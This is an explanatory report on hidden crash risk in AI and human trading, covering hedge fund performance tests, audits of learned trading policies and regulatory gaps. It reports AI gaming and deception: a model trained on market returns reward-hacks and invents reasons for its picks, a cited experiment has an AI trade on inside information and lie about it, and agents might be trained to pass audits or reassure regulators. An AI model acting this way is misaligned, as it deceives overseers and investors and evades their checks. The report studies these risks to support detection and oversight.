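Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested whether models learn from reports of their past breaches of risk limits. Five leading models made 52 weekly decisions about how much to hold of an S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether. A separate program cut back any position that broke its limits. In some runs the model then received a true report of these interventions, in others a report with invented figures, and in others no report.

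True reports brought some models' proposals closer to what the limits allowed and raised the returns of others, but no benefit held for every model. In some cases, a model earned more over the short test with an invented report or none at all than with a true one. False warnings could also make models too cautious, so anyone who could tamper with the reports could influence the trades.

In a test with 51 US shares, Xue found a more specific weakness. A model gave a separate reason for each company and proposed large positions in shares that usually move together, but the program then cut those positions. Each holding can look reasonable on its own while the portfolio is exposed to one large shared loss. The test covered only 40 hourly decisions, which is enough to show that the mistake occurs but not what it would cost in a crash.

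### Training a model on market returns

Training on market returns rewards a model directly for profitable trades, including lucky ones. *Trade-R1* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to pick Chinese shares after reading a long daily briefing. The reward was the return on its choices over the next ten days, minus the return on the CSI 300, an index of large mainland Chinese companies, and trading costs. The paper writes this reward as

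r = r\* + ξ,

where r\* is the part that sound reasoning earned and ξ is random market noise. Because ξ is large, a model that picks a share for a bad reason often gets a high reward anyway. The researchers call the result reward hacking. When they trained the model on returns alone, it came to favour past winners and to make up reasons for them, and its rate of unsupported statements rose from 1.9% to 22.5%.

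Their remedy uses a second model as a judge. A search program first finds the passages of the briefing that mention the chosen shares. The judge then scores how well the evidence supports the reasoning, how well the reasoning supports the decision and how well the evidence supports the decision. The average of the three is s, which runs from 0 to 1. In one version of the remedy, the reward is r + 2s. In the other, it is

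r × (0.5 + s) for a gain, and r × (2 − s) for a loss.

With this second formula, a 4% gain earns a reward of 6% if the reasoning is perfect and 2% if it is worthless. A 4% loss counts as a loss of 4% if the reasoning is perfect and 8% if it is worthless. When the researchers tried multiplying r by s instead, the model's reasoning got worse on losing trades, because a low s made the penalty smaller.

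The table shows the results for July to October 2025. The researchers trained on Chinese data only, so the US columns show how well the training carried over to another market.

| Reward used in training | Return, China | Maximum drawdown, China | Unsupported statements, China | Return, US | Maximum drawdown, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.6% | 9.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 5.1% |
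| Market return only | 37.6% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| r + 2s | 39.4% | 12.0% | 0.4% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Separate formulas for gains and losses | 37.8% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Market index | 17.9% | 4.2% | – | 10.4% | 3.0% |

The remedy almost eliminated unsupported statements in the Chinese test, but drawdowns there were slightly larger than after training on returns alone. In the US test, the model with no further training earned more than any of the trained versions. Both markets rose during these four months, so the test provides little evidence about crashes.

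Checking a model's reasoning wouldn't necessarily stop it from taking hidden tail risk, because the premium on crash insurance is a true and well-supported reason to sell that insurance.

The training method could also make large losses count for too little. It generates eight answers to the same briefing and converts each reward G into a score,

A = (G − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

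Suppose one answer invests in the example strategy and the other seven hold cash, with equally good reasoning. The standard deviation then grows in proportion to that one answer's gain or loss. The answer therefore gets the same score in every winning month and the negative of that score in every losing month, however large the loss. In effect, the method only counts wins and losses, which favours the example strategy even if crashes occur at their true frequency.

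This follows from the published formula, but the experiment couldn't have shown it because the model could only buy shares. Training on market returns doesn't always push a model toward selling options. SOTA, which Xie and Liu trained to trade options, ended up with the low win rate typical of an option buyer.

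## Can hidden tail exposure be detected?

An investor who suspects hidden tail risk often has only a fund's monthly returns to examine. Returns can show that a strategy behaves like option selling even before a crash, because option prices move every day. But no test on returns can rule out a kind of crash that has not yet affected them. A fund's positions are more informative, and if a learned policy runs the fund, an auditor can copy the policy and experiment on the copy.

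### Regressions on option returns

The usual test for skill regresses a fund's excess return on the market's and treats the leftover average, alpha, as the manager's contribution. If the fund sells puts, much of the premium is counted as alpha. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* shows this by adding the squared market return to the regression. Funds with a negative coefficient on that term, which do badly when the market moves a lot, had an average alpha of 0.60% to 0.95% a month, while funds with a positive coefficient had a negative alpha.

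A better regression includes the return on an option strategy that someone could have followed:

R = α + βM + cP + ε

R, M and P are the excess returns of the fund, the market and the option strategy over the same period, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If P is the return from selling puts, a positive c means that the fund tends to gain and lose money along with put sellers.

Researchers have tried different strategies for P. *The Risk in Hedge Fund Strategies* (Fung and Hsieh, 2001) used lookback straddles, which pay the difference between the highest and lowest price over a period. These explained the returns of trend-following funds better than standard indices did. Trend followers therefore resemble option buyers, and a fund whose returns move with those of the straddles would probably gain in a crash.

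*Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds* (Agarwal and Naik, 2004) found that many share-based hedge fund strategies had payoffs like a sold put on the market. Its put factor used strikes only 1% below the index. *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2013) objects that such a factor does little more than estimate one beta for rising markets and another for falling ones.

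Jurek and Stafford instead simulated portfolios that sold puts further from the current price. On 31 January 1996, with the S&P 500 at 636.02, one portfolio sold a put with a strike of 610 for $2.375. Guaranteeing the payout in full would have taken $603.56, so at a leverage of 2 the portfolio held half of that, $301.78. A month later it bought the put back for $1.875. Including $1.315 of interest, it earned 0.60% on its capital.

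They built four such portfolios and set the leverage of each so that its average return from 1996 to 2010 matched that of a broad hedge fund index before fees. They then regressed the index's quarterly excess return on that of an equal mix of the four. The slope was statistically indistinguishable from one, so when this mix of put-selling portfolios lost 10% in a quarter, the best estimate for hedge funds was also a loss of about 10%. The intercept was essentially zero, which left no excess return to attribute to skill. Standard factor models, by contrast, estimated alphas of 7% to 10% a year from the same returns.

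The zero intercept is weak evidence, because the researchers had matched the average returns in advance. The put portfolios also explained less of the quarterly variation than the standard models did, and adding them to those models didn't significantly improve the fit. The best support for the put portfolios comes from their close match to the losses in 1998 and 2008, and from a test on later data. For share-based funds, put portfolios chosen on returns up to mid-2003 matched both risk and return after that date better than the standard models did.

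A good match still doesn't show how much a fund could lose in a crash. The table shows three of the four portfolios and Lo's simulated fund, Capital Decimation Partners, whose leverage Jurek and Stafford estimate at about 7. The losses are calculated from the strikes and leverage, ignoring the premium, and assume the index has fallen 20% or 40% when the option expires.

| Strike of the puts sold | Leverage | Loss if index ends 20% lower | Loss if index ends 40% lower |
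|---|---|---|---|
| 4% below the index | 1.7 | 28% | 64% |
| 7% below | 2.0 | 28% | 71% |
| 13% below | 3.6 | 29% | 112% |
| 7% below (Capital Decimation Partners) | 7.0 | 98% | 248% |

The first three portfolios had the same average return and would lose almost the same amount in a 20% fall, but a 40% fall would bankrupt only the third. Returns from a period without such a fall don't reliably distinguish them.

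A fund's losses in an earlier crisis are useful evidence of hidden tail exposure. Jiang and Kelly (2012) found in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns* that the funds hit hardest in 1998 did predictably worse than others in 2007 and 2008. Funds that lost value when tail risk rose also earned over 6% a year more than funds that were hedged against it, which is consistent with collecting a premium for crash risk.

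None of this helps with the example strategy. Its crashes are unrelated to the market, so a regression on sixty crash-free months would show the whole 1% a month as alpha.

### A measure that resists gaming

The manipulation-proof performance measure, which Ingersoll and Welch derived with Goetzmann and Spiegel, replaces the standard deviation with a penalty that grows steeply as losses get larger:

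Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ)]^(1 − ρ) )

- rₜ is the fund's return in period t and fₜ is the riskless return, so the ratio in square brackets is the investor's wealth relative to a deposit.
- ρ is the investor's aversion to risk. If ρ is 3, the power is −2, so a period in which relative wealth halves counts as 4 and one in which it falls by 90% counts as 100.
- The sum runs over all T periods, and Δt is the length of a period in years.
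- The logarithm and the division turn the average into a yearly rate. Θ is the riskless excess return that the investor would find as good as the fund's record.

Each period enters the sum separately, so a manager can't improve the score by adjusting risk to earlier results, which is possible with the Sharpe ratio. Rácz explains that analysts can set ρ by dividing the benchmark's expected excess return by its variance, both in logarithmic terms. With ρ set this way, a manager without special information can't expect to score higher by departing from the benchmark. A market with an expected excess return of 6% and a volatility of 15% gives a ρ of about 2.7, and researchers have mostly used values from 2 to 4.

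With ρ at 3 and an interest rate of zero, a crash-free record of the example strategy scores 11.8% a year. A sixty-month record that includes one crash scores the same as one that loses 92% every month. In a simulator with crashes at their true frequency, the average score would be very low, even though the average Sharpe ratio of five-year episodes was about 1.8. The measure would be a much better training reward than the Sharpe ratio, but it can't detect a crash that isn't in the record.

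The doubt ratio, which Brown and colleagues derived from this measure, looks for records that are too good. As Rácz sets it out,

doubt ratio = Θ(2) / (Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2 ≈ 2x̄/s² + 1,

where Θ(2) and Θ(3) are the scores with ρ at 2 and 3, x̄ is the average excess return per period and s² is its variance. The result is roughly how risk-averse an investor would have to be to prefer a riskless deposit to the fund. Brown and colleagues found 34 of 1,710 hedge funds with ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of them.

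A crash-free record of the example strategy has a doubt ratio of about 201, so this test would flag the strategy before a crash. But leverage easily defeats the test. Doubling the position doubles the average and quadruples the variance, which lowers the ratio to about 101. Capital Decimation Partners would have had a ratio of only about 20.

Brown and colleagues used a simplified version of Θ based only on the mean and variance. Rácz found almost no difference between the two versions for 32 Hungarian funds, but recommended the original as more accurate. The two versions differ greatly when there are crashes. At the true odds and with ρ at 3, the example strategy scores −1% a month on the simplified version and −90% on the original.

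Even the original measure imposes only a small penalty for milder tail risk. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) considers a fund with a monthly volatility of 6% and sets ρ at 3. If returns follow a bell curve, risk lowers the score by ½ρσ², or about 6.5 percentage points a year. A skewness of −1 increases that reduction by about 3%, or 0.2 points a year. A manager who earns more than that by selling puts would still get a higher score. An investor whose risk aversion matches ρ should accept that trade, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but a good score doesn't show that tail risk is low. The penalty for tail risk rises with volatility and ρ.

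### How long a record would have to be

If a crash has a 1% chance of happening each month, an investor needs about 25 years of data (298 months) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a crash happens on average once in 700 months, the investor needs about 175 years. Five years without a crash can't rule out, at the 95% level, a monthly crash probability as high as 4.9%. Daily reports over those five years would not help, because they don't make a crash any more likely to happen in that time.

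Investors can't solve the problem of hidden tail risk with a better statistic or fee contract. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows why with an invented manager, Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million. Oz sells 111 contracts at their fair price of $100,000 each. Each contract pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens during the year, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. Oz then puts the fund's roughly $111 million in Treasury bills that yield 4%. There is a 90% chance that the contracts expire worthless and the fund earns 15.5% for the year. Otherwise the fund pays out $111 million, leaving investors with about $4.5 million. Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a payout, and expects to earn more than $19 million in fees.

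The same method can copy any record of outperformance. Suppose a skilled manager multiplies the benchmark's return by x in some year. An unskilled manager holding w in the benchmark can sell xw contracts, each of which pays the benchmark's return on $1 with probability 1 − 1/x. At fair prices this brings in (x − 1)w, so the fund has xw and can cover every payout. With probability 1/x it pays nothing and matches the skilled manager exactly, and otherwise it loses everything. The chance of keeping this up for T years is

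1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

An imitator has a 74% chance of producing the same record as a manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years. The chance falls to 39% if the manager beats it by 10% a year, and to 16% at 20%.

The argument assumes that the manager can sell such options at a fair price without trading costs, that investors see only returns and don't withdraw early, and that fees are never negative. Trading costs would make imitation harder, and overpriced options would make it easier.

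Penalties for poor results don't separate the two managers either. Suppose managers must deposit $10 for each $100 they manage and lose it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can earn 3% a year could turn that $10 into $13.44 over ten years without any clients, so the fee must be worth more than $3.44 to attract them. An imitator has a 74.4% chance of collecting the fee and a 25.6% chance of losing the deposit. With a $3.44 fee, the expected gain and the expected loss are both $2.56. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore attracts a risk-neutral imitator too. The proof doesn't cover fear of prosecution or of a ruined reputation, which might still deter some people.

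A returns test can allow for a crash that hasn't happened yet, but a fund needs very large gains to pass it. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, start from the fact that $1 in a fund without skill has an expected value of at most $1, after removing the riskless return and the market's contribution. If the fund can't lose more than everything, its chance of reaching $20 is at most one in 20, whatever pattern its returns follow. An investor who wants to reject luck at the 5% level must therefore wait for this adjusted value to grow twentyfold.

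The researchers tried this on an invented fund that gained an extra 2% every six months at the risk of losing everything. An ordinary t-test gave a t-statistic of 17, overwhelming evidence of skill, while the new test gave a p-value of 0.14. For Berkshire Hathaway from 1976 to 2010, the p-value was 0.013. Sixty crash-free months of the example strategy would turn $1 into about $1.81, for a p-value of 0.55. Reaching $20 would take about 25 years without a crash.

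Because the test is so cautious, even an honest manager whose fund really beats the market by 4% a year would need 76 years to pass. Calculating what the returns would have been with leverage makes the test more powerful, but Foster and colleagues have to deduct the cost of insuring the leveraged position against bankruptcy.

### What positions add

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, which Foster and Young published in 2010, concludes that reforms to managers' pay won't stop gaming unless investors can also see positions and strategies. A list of holdings would expose Oz at once. For a more complicated portfolio, an analyst can calculate how much its value changes when prices, volatility and time change:

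profit ≈ delta × (price change) + ½ × gamma × (price change)² + vega × (change in volatility) + time decay

Gamma is the change in delta when the price rises by a dollar, and vega is the profit from a one-point rise in the volatility priced into options. In this example, a trader sells a one-month put with a strike of $93 on an index at $100. The trader receives $0.28, the Black–Scholes price with 20% volatility and no interest. The table shows the trader's profit or loss from each source on an ordinary day, when the index rises by 0.5%, and in an overnight crash, when the index falls by 20% and volatility jumps to 50%.

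| Source of profit | Ordinary day | Overnight crash |
|---|---|---|
| Price (delta) | +$0.05 | −$1.99 |
| Size of the move (gamma) | −$0.00 | −$6.05 |
| Volatility (vega) | $0.00 | −$1.51 |
| Time decay | +$0.02 | $0.00 |
| Total of the four | +$0.07 | −$9.54 |
| Actual change in value | +$0.07 | −$13.68 |

If a fund's profits over a year come largely from time decay and its positions have negative gamma, an analyst can conclude that the fund is selling insurance against large moves, even if it has never had a losing month.

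The sensitivities work well on an ordinary day but miss almost a third of the crash loss, because they change as the price falls. Puts with strikes 20% below the index would have almost no delta, gamma or vega on a calm day. An analyst should therefore revalue every position under each crash scenario instead of relying on sensitivities. The analyst should also get the position data from an independent administrator or broker, since the managers of Structured Alpha altered the risk reports they gave clients.

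A snapshot of holdings isn't enough to detect tail exposure in a fund like Lo's second hypothetical one, which took on the risk of selling crash insurance by trading only shares. Shares have no gamma, but the fund created it by changing its position as prices moved. In one week it bought about 7,200 more shares of one security for every dollar the price fell. Two snapshots can suggest such a pattern, but the analyst needs the trading rule to know how far it continues.

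### Auditing a learned policy

A human manager can describe a trading rule wrongly or fail to follow it in a crisis. If the rule is a learned policy, an auditor can simulate how it would trade in a crash that hasn't happened. The auditor then doesn't have to wait 25 years to find out how much the system would lose, though the simulation doesn't show how likely the crash is.

An audit could proceed as follows:

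1. Copy the whole system, including any prompts, risk limits and the program that places orders, and turn off further learning.
2. Read the reward and the rule that developers used to pick this version. Calculate the score the example strategy would get, with and without a crash, and check which crashes the training data contain.
3. Run the copy through several years of calm prices, so that it builds up the positions it would normally hold.
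4. Stop on randomly chosen days and recalculate the value of those positions after sudden moves, such as a 40% fall in shares, a violent rebound or a jump in the yen.
5. Let the copy trade through slower versions of the same crashes, with higher margin requirements and fewer willing buyers.
6. Change one input at a time, keep the others fixed and record how the trades change.
7. Compare the worst losses with the amount the investor agreed to risk.

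Steps 4 and 5 can give very different results. Suppose an agent holds 50 shares at $100 and buys five more for every dollar the price falls. If the price drops overnight to $60, the agent loses $2,000. If the price slides gradually to $80 and then drops overnight to $60, the agent loses $5,000, because it holds 150 shares when the overnight drop comes.

In step 6, the agent's own past returns are a good input to vary, because an agent gaming a Sharpe ratio will take more risk after a poor start than after a lucky one. The auditor can also lower the price of crash insurance to its fair level and check whether the agent still sells it, even though the sale then earns nothing on average.

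Researchers have tried several of these steps separately. François and colleagues ran their hedging network on simulated prices and separated its speculative trades from the hedge. Chen and colleagues retrained an agent in different markets to see how its tail losses changed. Luo and colleagues hid language-model agents' portfolios from them, and Xue gave such agents false reports about their risk. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded market situations to test consistency rather than exposure to crashes. No published study seems to have carried out the whole procedure on a deployed trading agent.

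Barton and colleagues' replays suggest that a single run of a scenario proves little, because a model can trade differently each time it meets the same situation. An auditor needs 59 runs of each scenario to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a dangerous trade that the model makes in 5% of runs.

The audit also fails if the scenarios are wrong. A momentum strategy could pass every test of a falling market and still collapse in the rebound. A simulator in which other traders are never forced to sell would miss a repeat of August 2007. An auditor who replays a famous crash to a language model should change names, dates and price levels, so that the model can't match the crash to its training data.

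Developers can make this worse by selecting or training agents to pass the audit. If they know the scenarios, this process will favour agents whose losses fall just outside them. Foster and Young think it is extremely hard to design a measure of risk exposure that nobody can get around with derivatives. It would help if auditors kept some scenarios secret and changed them for each audit, but they can't test for a crash that nobody has thought of.

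A policy that keeps learning can pass an audit and later become dangerous. Suppose an agent starts with the equivalent of 100 months of experience with the example strategy, including one crash. It correctly estimates the chance of a crash at 1% a month and expects no profit. After 60 more months without a crash, it has seen one crash in 160 months, and its estimate falls to about 0.6%. It now expects to earn almost 0.4% a month, so if its reward is profit, it will invest everything.

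To test for this, the auditor can let a second copy of the agent keep learning through a long simulated calm period, then add the crash. The developer should repeat the audit after every change to the model, the prompt or the customer's settings. Between audits, a separate program that the agent can't change should recalculate the crash losses every day and block any trade that would push them over the agreed limit.

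## Which tail risks do regulators fail to measure?

Regulators measure the risks of banks, hedge funds and other funds mainly with VaR, expected shortfall (their name for CVaR) and a limited set of stress scenarios. A position can look safe on all of these measures and still lose most of its capital in a rare crash. There is a good argument that trading systems will drift toward such positions, but little direct evidence that they have.

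### What the rules measure

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wants banks that use their own risk models to calculate expected shortfall at 97.5%, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The basic horizon is ten trading days, but it can be as long as 120 for assets that are slow to sell. Banks must base the figure on a period of market stress, chosen from data going back at least to 2007. The older rules use value at risk (VaR) at 99% over ten days, plus a VaR calculated from a stressed period. Supervisors also run stress tests, every year for the largest US banks and every two years in the EU and the UK.

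Funds sold to the public face limits on derivatives. In the US, the SEC's Rule 18f-4 sets a VaR limit, and the EU's UCITS rules for retail funds contain a similar one. Hedge funds mostly have to file confidential reports instead, on Form PF in the US and under the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD) in the EU. The UK inherited both sets of EU rules.

| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
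| Expected shortfall for banks | Proposed in 2023, not adopted by the end of 2025 | Planned for January 2027, as of 2025 | Planned for January 2028, as of 2025 |
| VaR limit for public funds (99% confidence) | 20% of net assets over 20 trading days, or twice the VaR of a reference portfolio | 20% of net assets over one month, or twice the VaR of a reference portfolio | Same as the EU |
| Hedge fund reports | Quarterly for managers with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds | Quarterly for the largest managers | Quarterly for the largest managers |

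The hedge fund reports are also changing. US regulators expanded Form PF in 2024, but in September 2025 they postponed the new version to October 2026. A revised EU directive is due to widen the European reports from April 2027.

### Positions that pass

Expected shortfall works well if the bank's model has the right odds. If a position has a 1% chance of losing 60% of its capital within ten days and otherwise roughly breaks even, its expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is about 24%, while its VaR at that level is about zero. But the data used to estimate those odds may not include a crash. The Hong Kong dollar, for example, has stayed within a narrow band against the US dollar since 2005. Suppose a bank sells options on $100 million of the currency that pay out only if it falls more than 5% below that band. No exchange-rate move since 2007 would have triggered a payout, so the calculated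 loss is small and comes mostly from changes in the options' market price. If the currency fell 30% below the band, the bank would lose about $25 million. Supervisors can catch some of this risk with their standard method for banks without approved models, which applies a fixed shock to exchange rates regardless of their history, or with a stress test in which the currency falls out of its band.

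A VaR limit can miss the risk of a crash even when the probabilities behind it are correct. Basak and Shapiro showed that such a limit gives investors no reason to insure against the worst outcomes. Suppose an index is at $100, and a fund with $100 of net assets sells three puts on it for $0.16 each, with a strike of $88 and 20 trading days to expiry. If the index has a volatility of 15% and its returns follow a bell curve, it has a 1% chance of falling by more than about 9% in that time. The puts would still expire worthless after a 9% fall, so a 99% VaR calculated at expiry is zero. The fund would earn almost 6% a year in premiums by repeating the trade, but a 30% fall in the index by expiry would cost it more than half of its assets.

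Using historical data instead of a bell curve might not help, because the SEC requires at least three years of data, and the three years to late 2026 don't include the March 2020 crash. The rule also requires weekly stress tests, which could reveal the danger, but it sets no limit on the losses they show.

A smaller version of this position can avoid the US limit. The SEC exempts funds whose derivatives exposure is no more than 10% of net assets, and it lets them calculate an option's exposure by multiplying its face value by its delta. With two puts instead of three, the exposure is about 9.7%. The fund would still need written policies for managing the risk, but no VaR test would apply. A 30% fall in the index would cost the fund about 36% of its assets.

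Large hedge funds must report on Form PF how they would fare if share prices fell by 20% or if the volatility priced into options rose by ten points. A hypothetical fund with $100 of capital sells four one-month puts with a strike 25% below the index, priced at a volatility of 45%.

| Scenario | Loss, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| Volatility rises by ten points | 0.6% |
| Index falls 20% overnight, with no change in volatility | 8% |
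| Index falls 40% overnight, with no change in volatility | 60% |

The first two losses would look tolerable in a report, and the form doesn't cover the third scenario. Large US funds must also report within 72 hours if they lose 20% of their value in ten business days, but they would file that report only after the crash.

Regulators' risk calculations generally start from the positions a firm holds today, so they can miss the risk from trades a learned policy would make later. For example, an agent might buy more shares as the price falls. A fund rule that limits derivatives would not restrict this agent, because it holds none, and a test of a sudden crash would leave out the shares it would buy in a slower decline. To measure this risk, a regulator would need the agent's trading rule as well as its holdings.

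None of these rules was written for agents that trade in a retail customer's brokerage account, such as those at Robinhood. Brokers' margin requirements limit how much such an agent can borrow or how many options it can sell, but they mainly protect the broker from unpaid debt.

### The argument that optimisers will find the gaps

Gensler and Bailey (2020) warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that wide use of deep learning could make financial firms more alike and create regulatory gaps. They thought existing rules would probably fall short because regulators had designed them for older methods of data analysis.

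In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) argue that firms would come to exploit such gaps because they and their trading systems maximise expected profit subject to regulators' rules and their own risk limits. A rule against risk-taking therefore becomes an obstacle to overcome. A firm needs to find only one loophole, while a supervisor has to monitor the whole financial system and predict how firms will react when it closes a loophole. Daníelsson and colleagues call this "optimisation against the system".

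A trading system can take on hidden crash risk without any intention to evade the rules. Suppose two strategies both have a VaR of 2%, but one earns 0.3% a month and the other earns 0.5% because it also collects a premium for crash risk that VaR leaves out. A system that maximises profit under a VaR limit will choose the second. The argument is much weaker where crash risk earns no premium, as seems to be true of many S&P 500 options since 2012.

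The paper cites an experiment in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being told to. Its financial examples of optimisation against the system involve human decisions. Many institutions bought structured credit, such as securities built from pools of mortgages, before 2008 without realising it was dangerous. Speculators in some carry trades deliberately exploited legal loopholes. The paper also describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories. EURISKO shows that a search program can find a loophole that a game's designers missed, but a wargame is much simpler than a financial market.

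Much of the paper is about regulators that use AI themselves. If a regulator's AI had fixed objectives, it would be predictable, and traders could learn by trial and error what it allows. The AI could vary its responses at random, but that would raise legal problems.

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Daníelsson and Uthemann, 2023) argues that supervisors can monitor only a small part of the financial system and often learn which data they needed only after a crisis has begun. Daníelsson and Uthemann expect that most malicious use of AI will come from employees who stay within the law but act against the interests of society or even their own firm. A trader who is paid for steady returns and uses AI to produce them by taking on hidden tail risk would fit that description. They also say that AI will easily evade oversight, but they don't test this.

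In *AI and financial stability*, slides for a banking supervision conference, Daníelsson (2025) adds that gaps arise where one regulator's responsibilities end and another's begin. As evidence of misaligned objectives, the slides cite an experiment in which an AI was told to obey securities laws and maximise profits, but traded on inside information and lied about it.

That experiment shows that a model can break an explicit rule, and the 2008 crisis shows that regulators can miss a large risk. Neither shows a learning system taking on unmeasured tail risk because a regulation limited its measured risk. Chen and colleagues' hedging agents had a VaR objective and did not exploit it, but they couldn't trade options. A better experiment would let two groups of agents trade options, one under a VaR limit and the other under a limit on crash losses, and compare how much crash insurance each group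 sold.

### Reasons for doubt

People were exploiting these gaps long before AI. In February 2018, LJM Preservation and Growth, a US mutual fund that sold options, lost about 80% of its value within days. The SEC adopted its current VaR limit two years later. Better measures would not have stopped the managers of Structured Alpha from falsifying their risk reports. AI might therefore add little to an old problem, although it makes searching for loopholes easier.

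Many firms also have stricter limits than regulators require, and few let AI trade by itself. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, found that 80% of responding firms used AI agents to support human decisions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a Financial Times report in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), wrote that fewer than a tenth of respondents expected agents to execute trades within a year, and that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and they described their own practices.

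Human approval is a weaker safeguard against hidden tail risk than against a runaway agent. If an automated search selects a put-selling strategy for its excellent backtest and a manager approves it, the fund takes on the same crash risk as it would if an agent had made the trades without approval.

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at the time from the use of AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall added that the FPC also had to look for risks it hadn't thought of.

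### The Bank of England in 2026

The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed in a letter published in April, saying it was running scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden (2026) warned in *Agents of change* that agents' objectives could drift from their original goals or from public policy. She said that existing rules weren't designed for autonomous agents and that having a person check every action was unlikely to be realistic. Possible safeguards include adding public policy goals to agents' objectives and setting automatic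 limits that could halt trading across a market.

In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England asked whether regulators have the data and powers to monitor and contain the combined behaviour of many AI trading systems. It described Project Logos, run jointly with the Bank for International Settlements, in which language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project could also provide evidence on hidden tail risk if the agents can sell options and the simulation includes crashes.

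The July report acknowledges that the Bank has only partial information on the risks hedge funds take and incomplete coverage of funds based outside the UK. One chart in the report adds up equity derivatives by gross face value, which helps track leverage but doesn't show which funds have sold crash insurance. A fund that has bought $100 million of puts would add the same amount to that total as a fund that has sold $100 million of them.

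In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents. Business Quarter reported that the FPC still saw only limited use of such agents in systemically important functions, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

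The Bank had therefore become more concerned since October 2025, though mainly about how agents might behave together. In its warnings, it did not identify any deployed trading agent that had built up hidden tail exposure.

### Better data and tests, and what they would cost

The simplest improvement would be to ask every large fund and bank for its loss after a much bigger shock, such as a 40% overnight fall in shares with a jump in volatility. Firms would have to revalue each option in full instead of estimating the loss from its delta. This would reveal the put-selling positions described above. A firm that already prices its options daily could do this at little cost, but a small manager might have to buy software or pay an outside administrator. Regulators would also need scenarios for other markets, such as broken currency pegs and sharp rebounds in the shares that momentum funds have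 sold short.

Regulators could calculate some of these losses themselves. UK and EU derivatives reports include an option's strike and which side sold it, and the Bank of England already combines derivatives and lending data with information about funds. Calculating crash losses from these data would take staff, computing power and agreements with foreign regulators, since a fund can hold half of a position in London and half elsewhere. A UK taskforce on reporting wants firms to report data only once, and only where the benefit justifies the burden, which would limit firms' costs.

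Daníelsson suggests that firms using learned systems report which models they use, what they use them for, and any major changes or incidents. To help regulators detect hidden tail risk, firms should also report what each system was rewarded for, which score developers used to choose the final version, and which crashes were in the training data. Firms may object that this gives away trade secrets. Daníelsson warns that forcing firms to open up their models would make the firms less competitive and the models easier to attack.

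A regulator could avoid some of that by questioning the system without inspecting it. Under another of Daníelsson's proposals, a regulator's AI would connect directly to a firm's AI and ask how it would respond to a shock, perhaps without the firm having to share its data. The regulator may have to buy the necessary expertise from outside companies. Developers could also train the firm's AI to give reassuring answers to familiar scenarios, which is a problem for any auditor of a learned policy.

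False alarms could take up much of supervisors' time. Suppose 50 of 5,000 funds have a dangerous hidden exposure, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the safe funds. It would flag 40 dangerous funds and about 248 safe ones, so roughly six in seven investigations would find nothing. Daníelsson and Uthemann warn that monitoring on this scale could also discourage risk-taking that society wants. Supervisors could spend less time on false alarms by first asking flagged funds for a full revaluation of their positions, and investigating further only if the crash loss exceeds what investors have agreed to risk.
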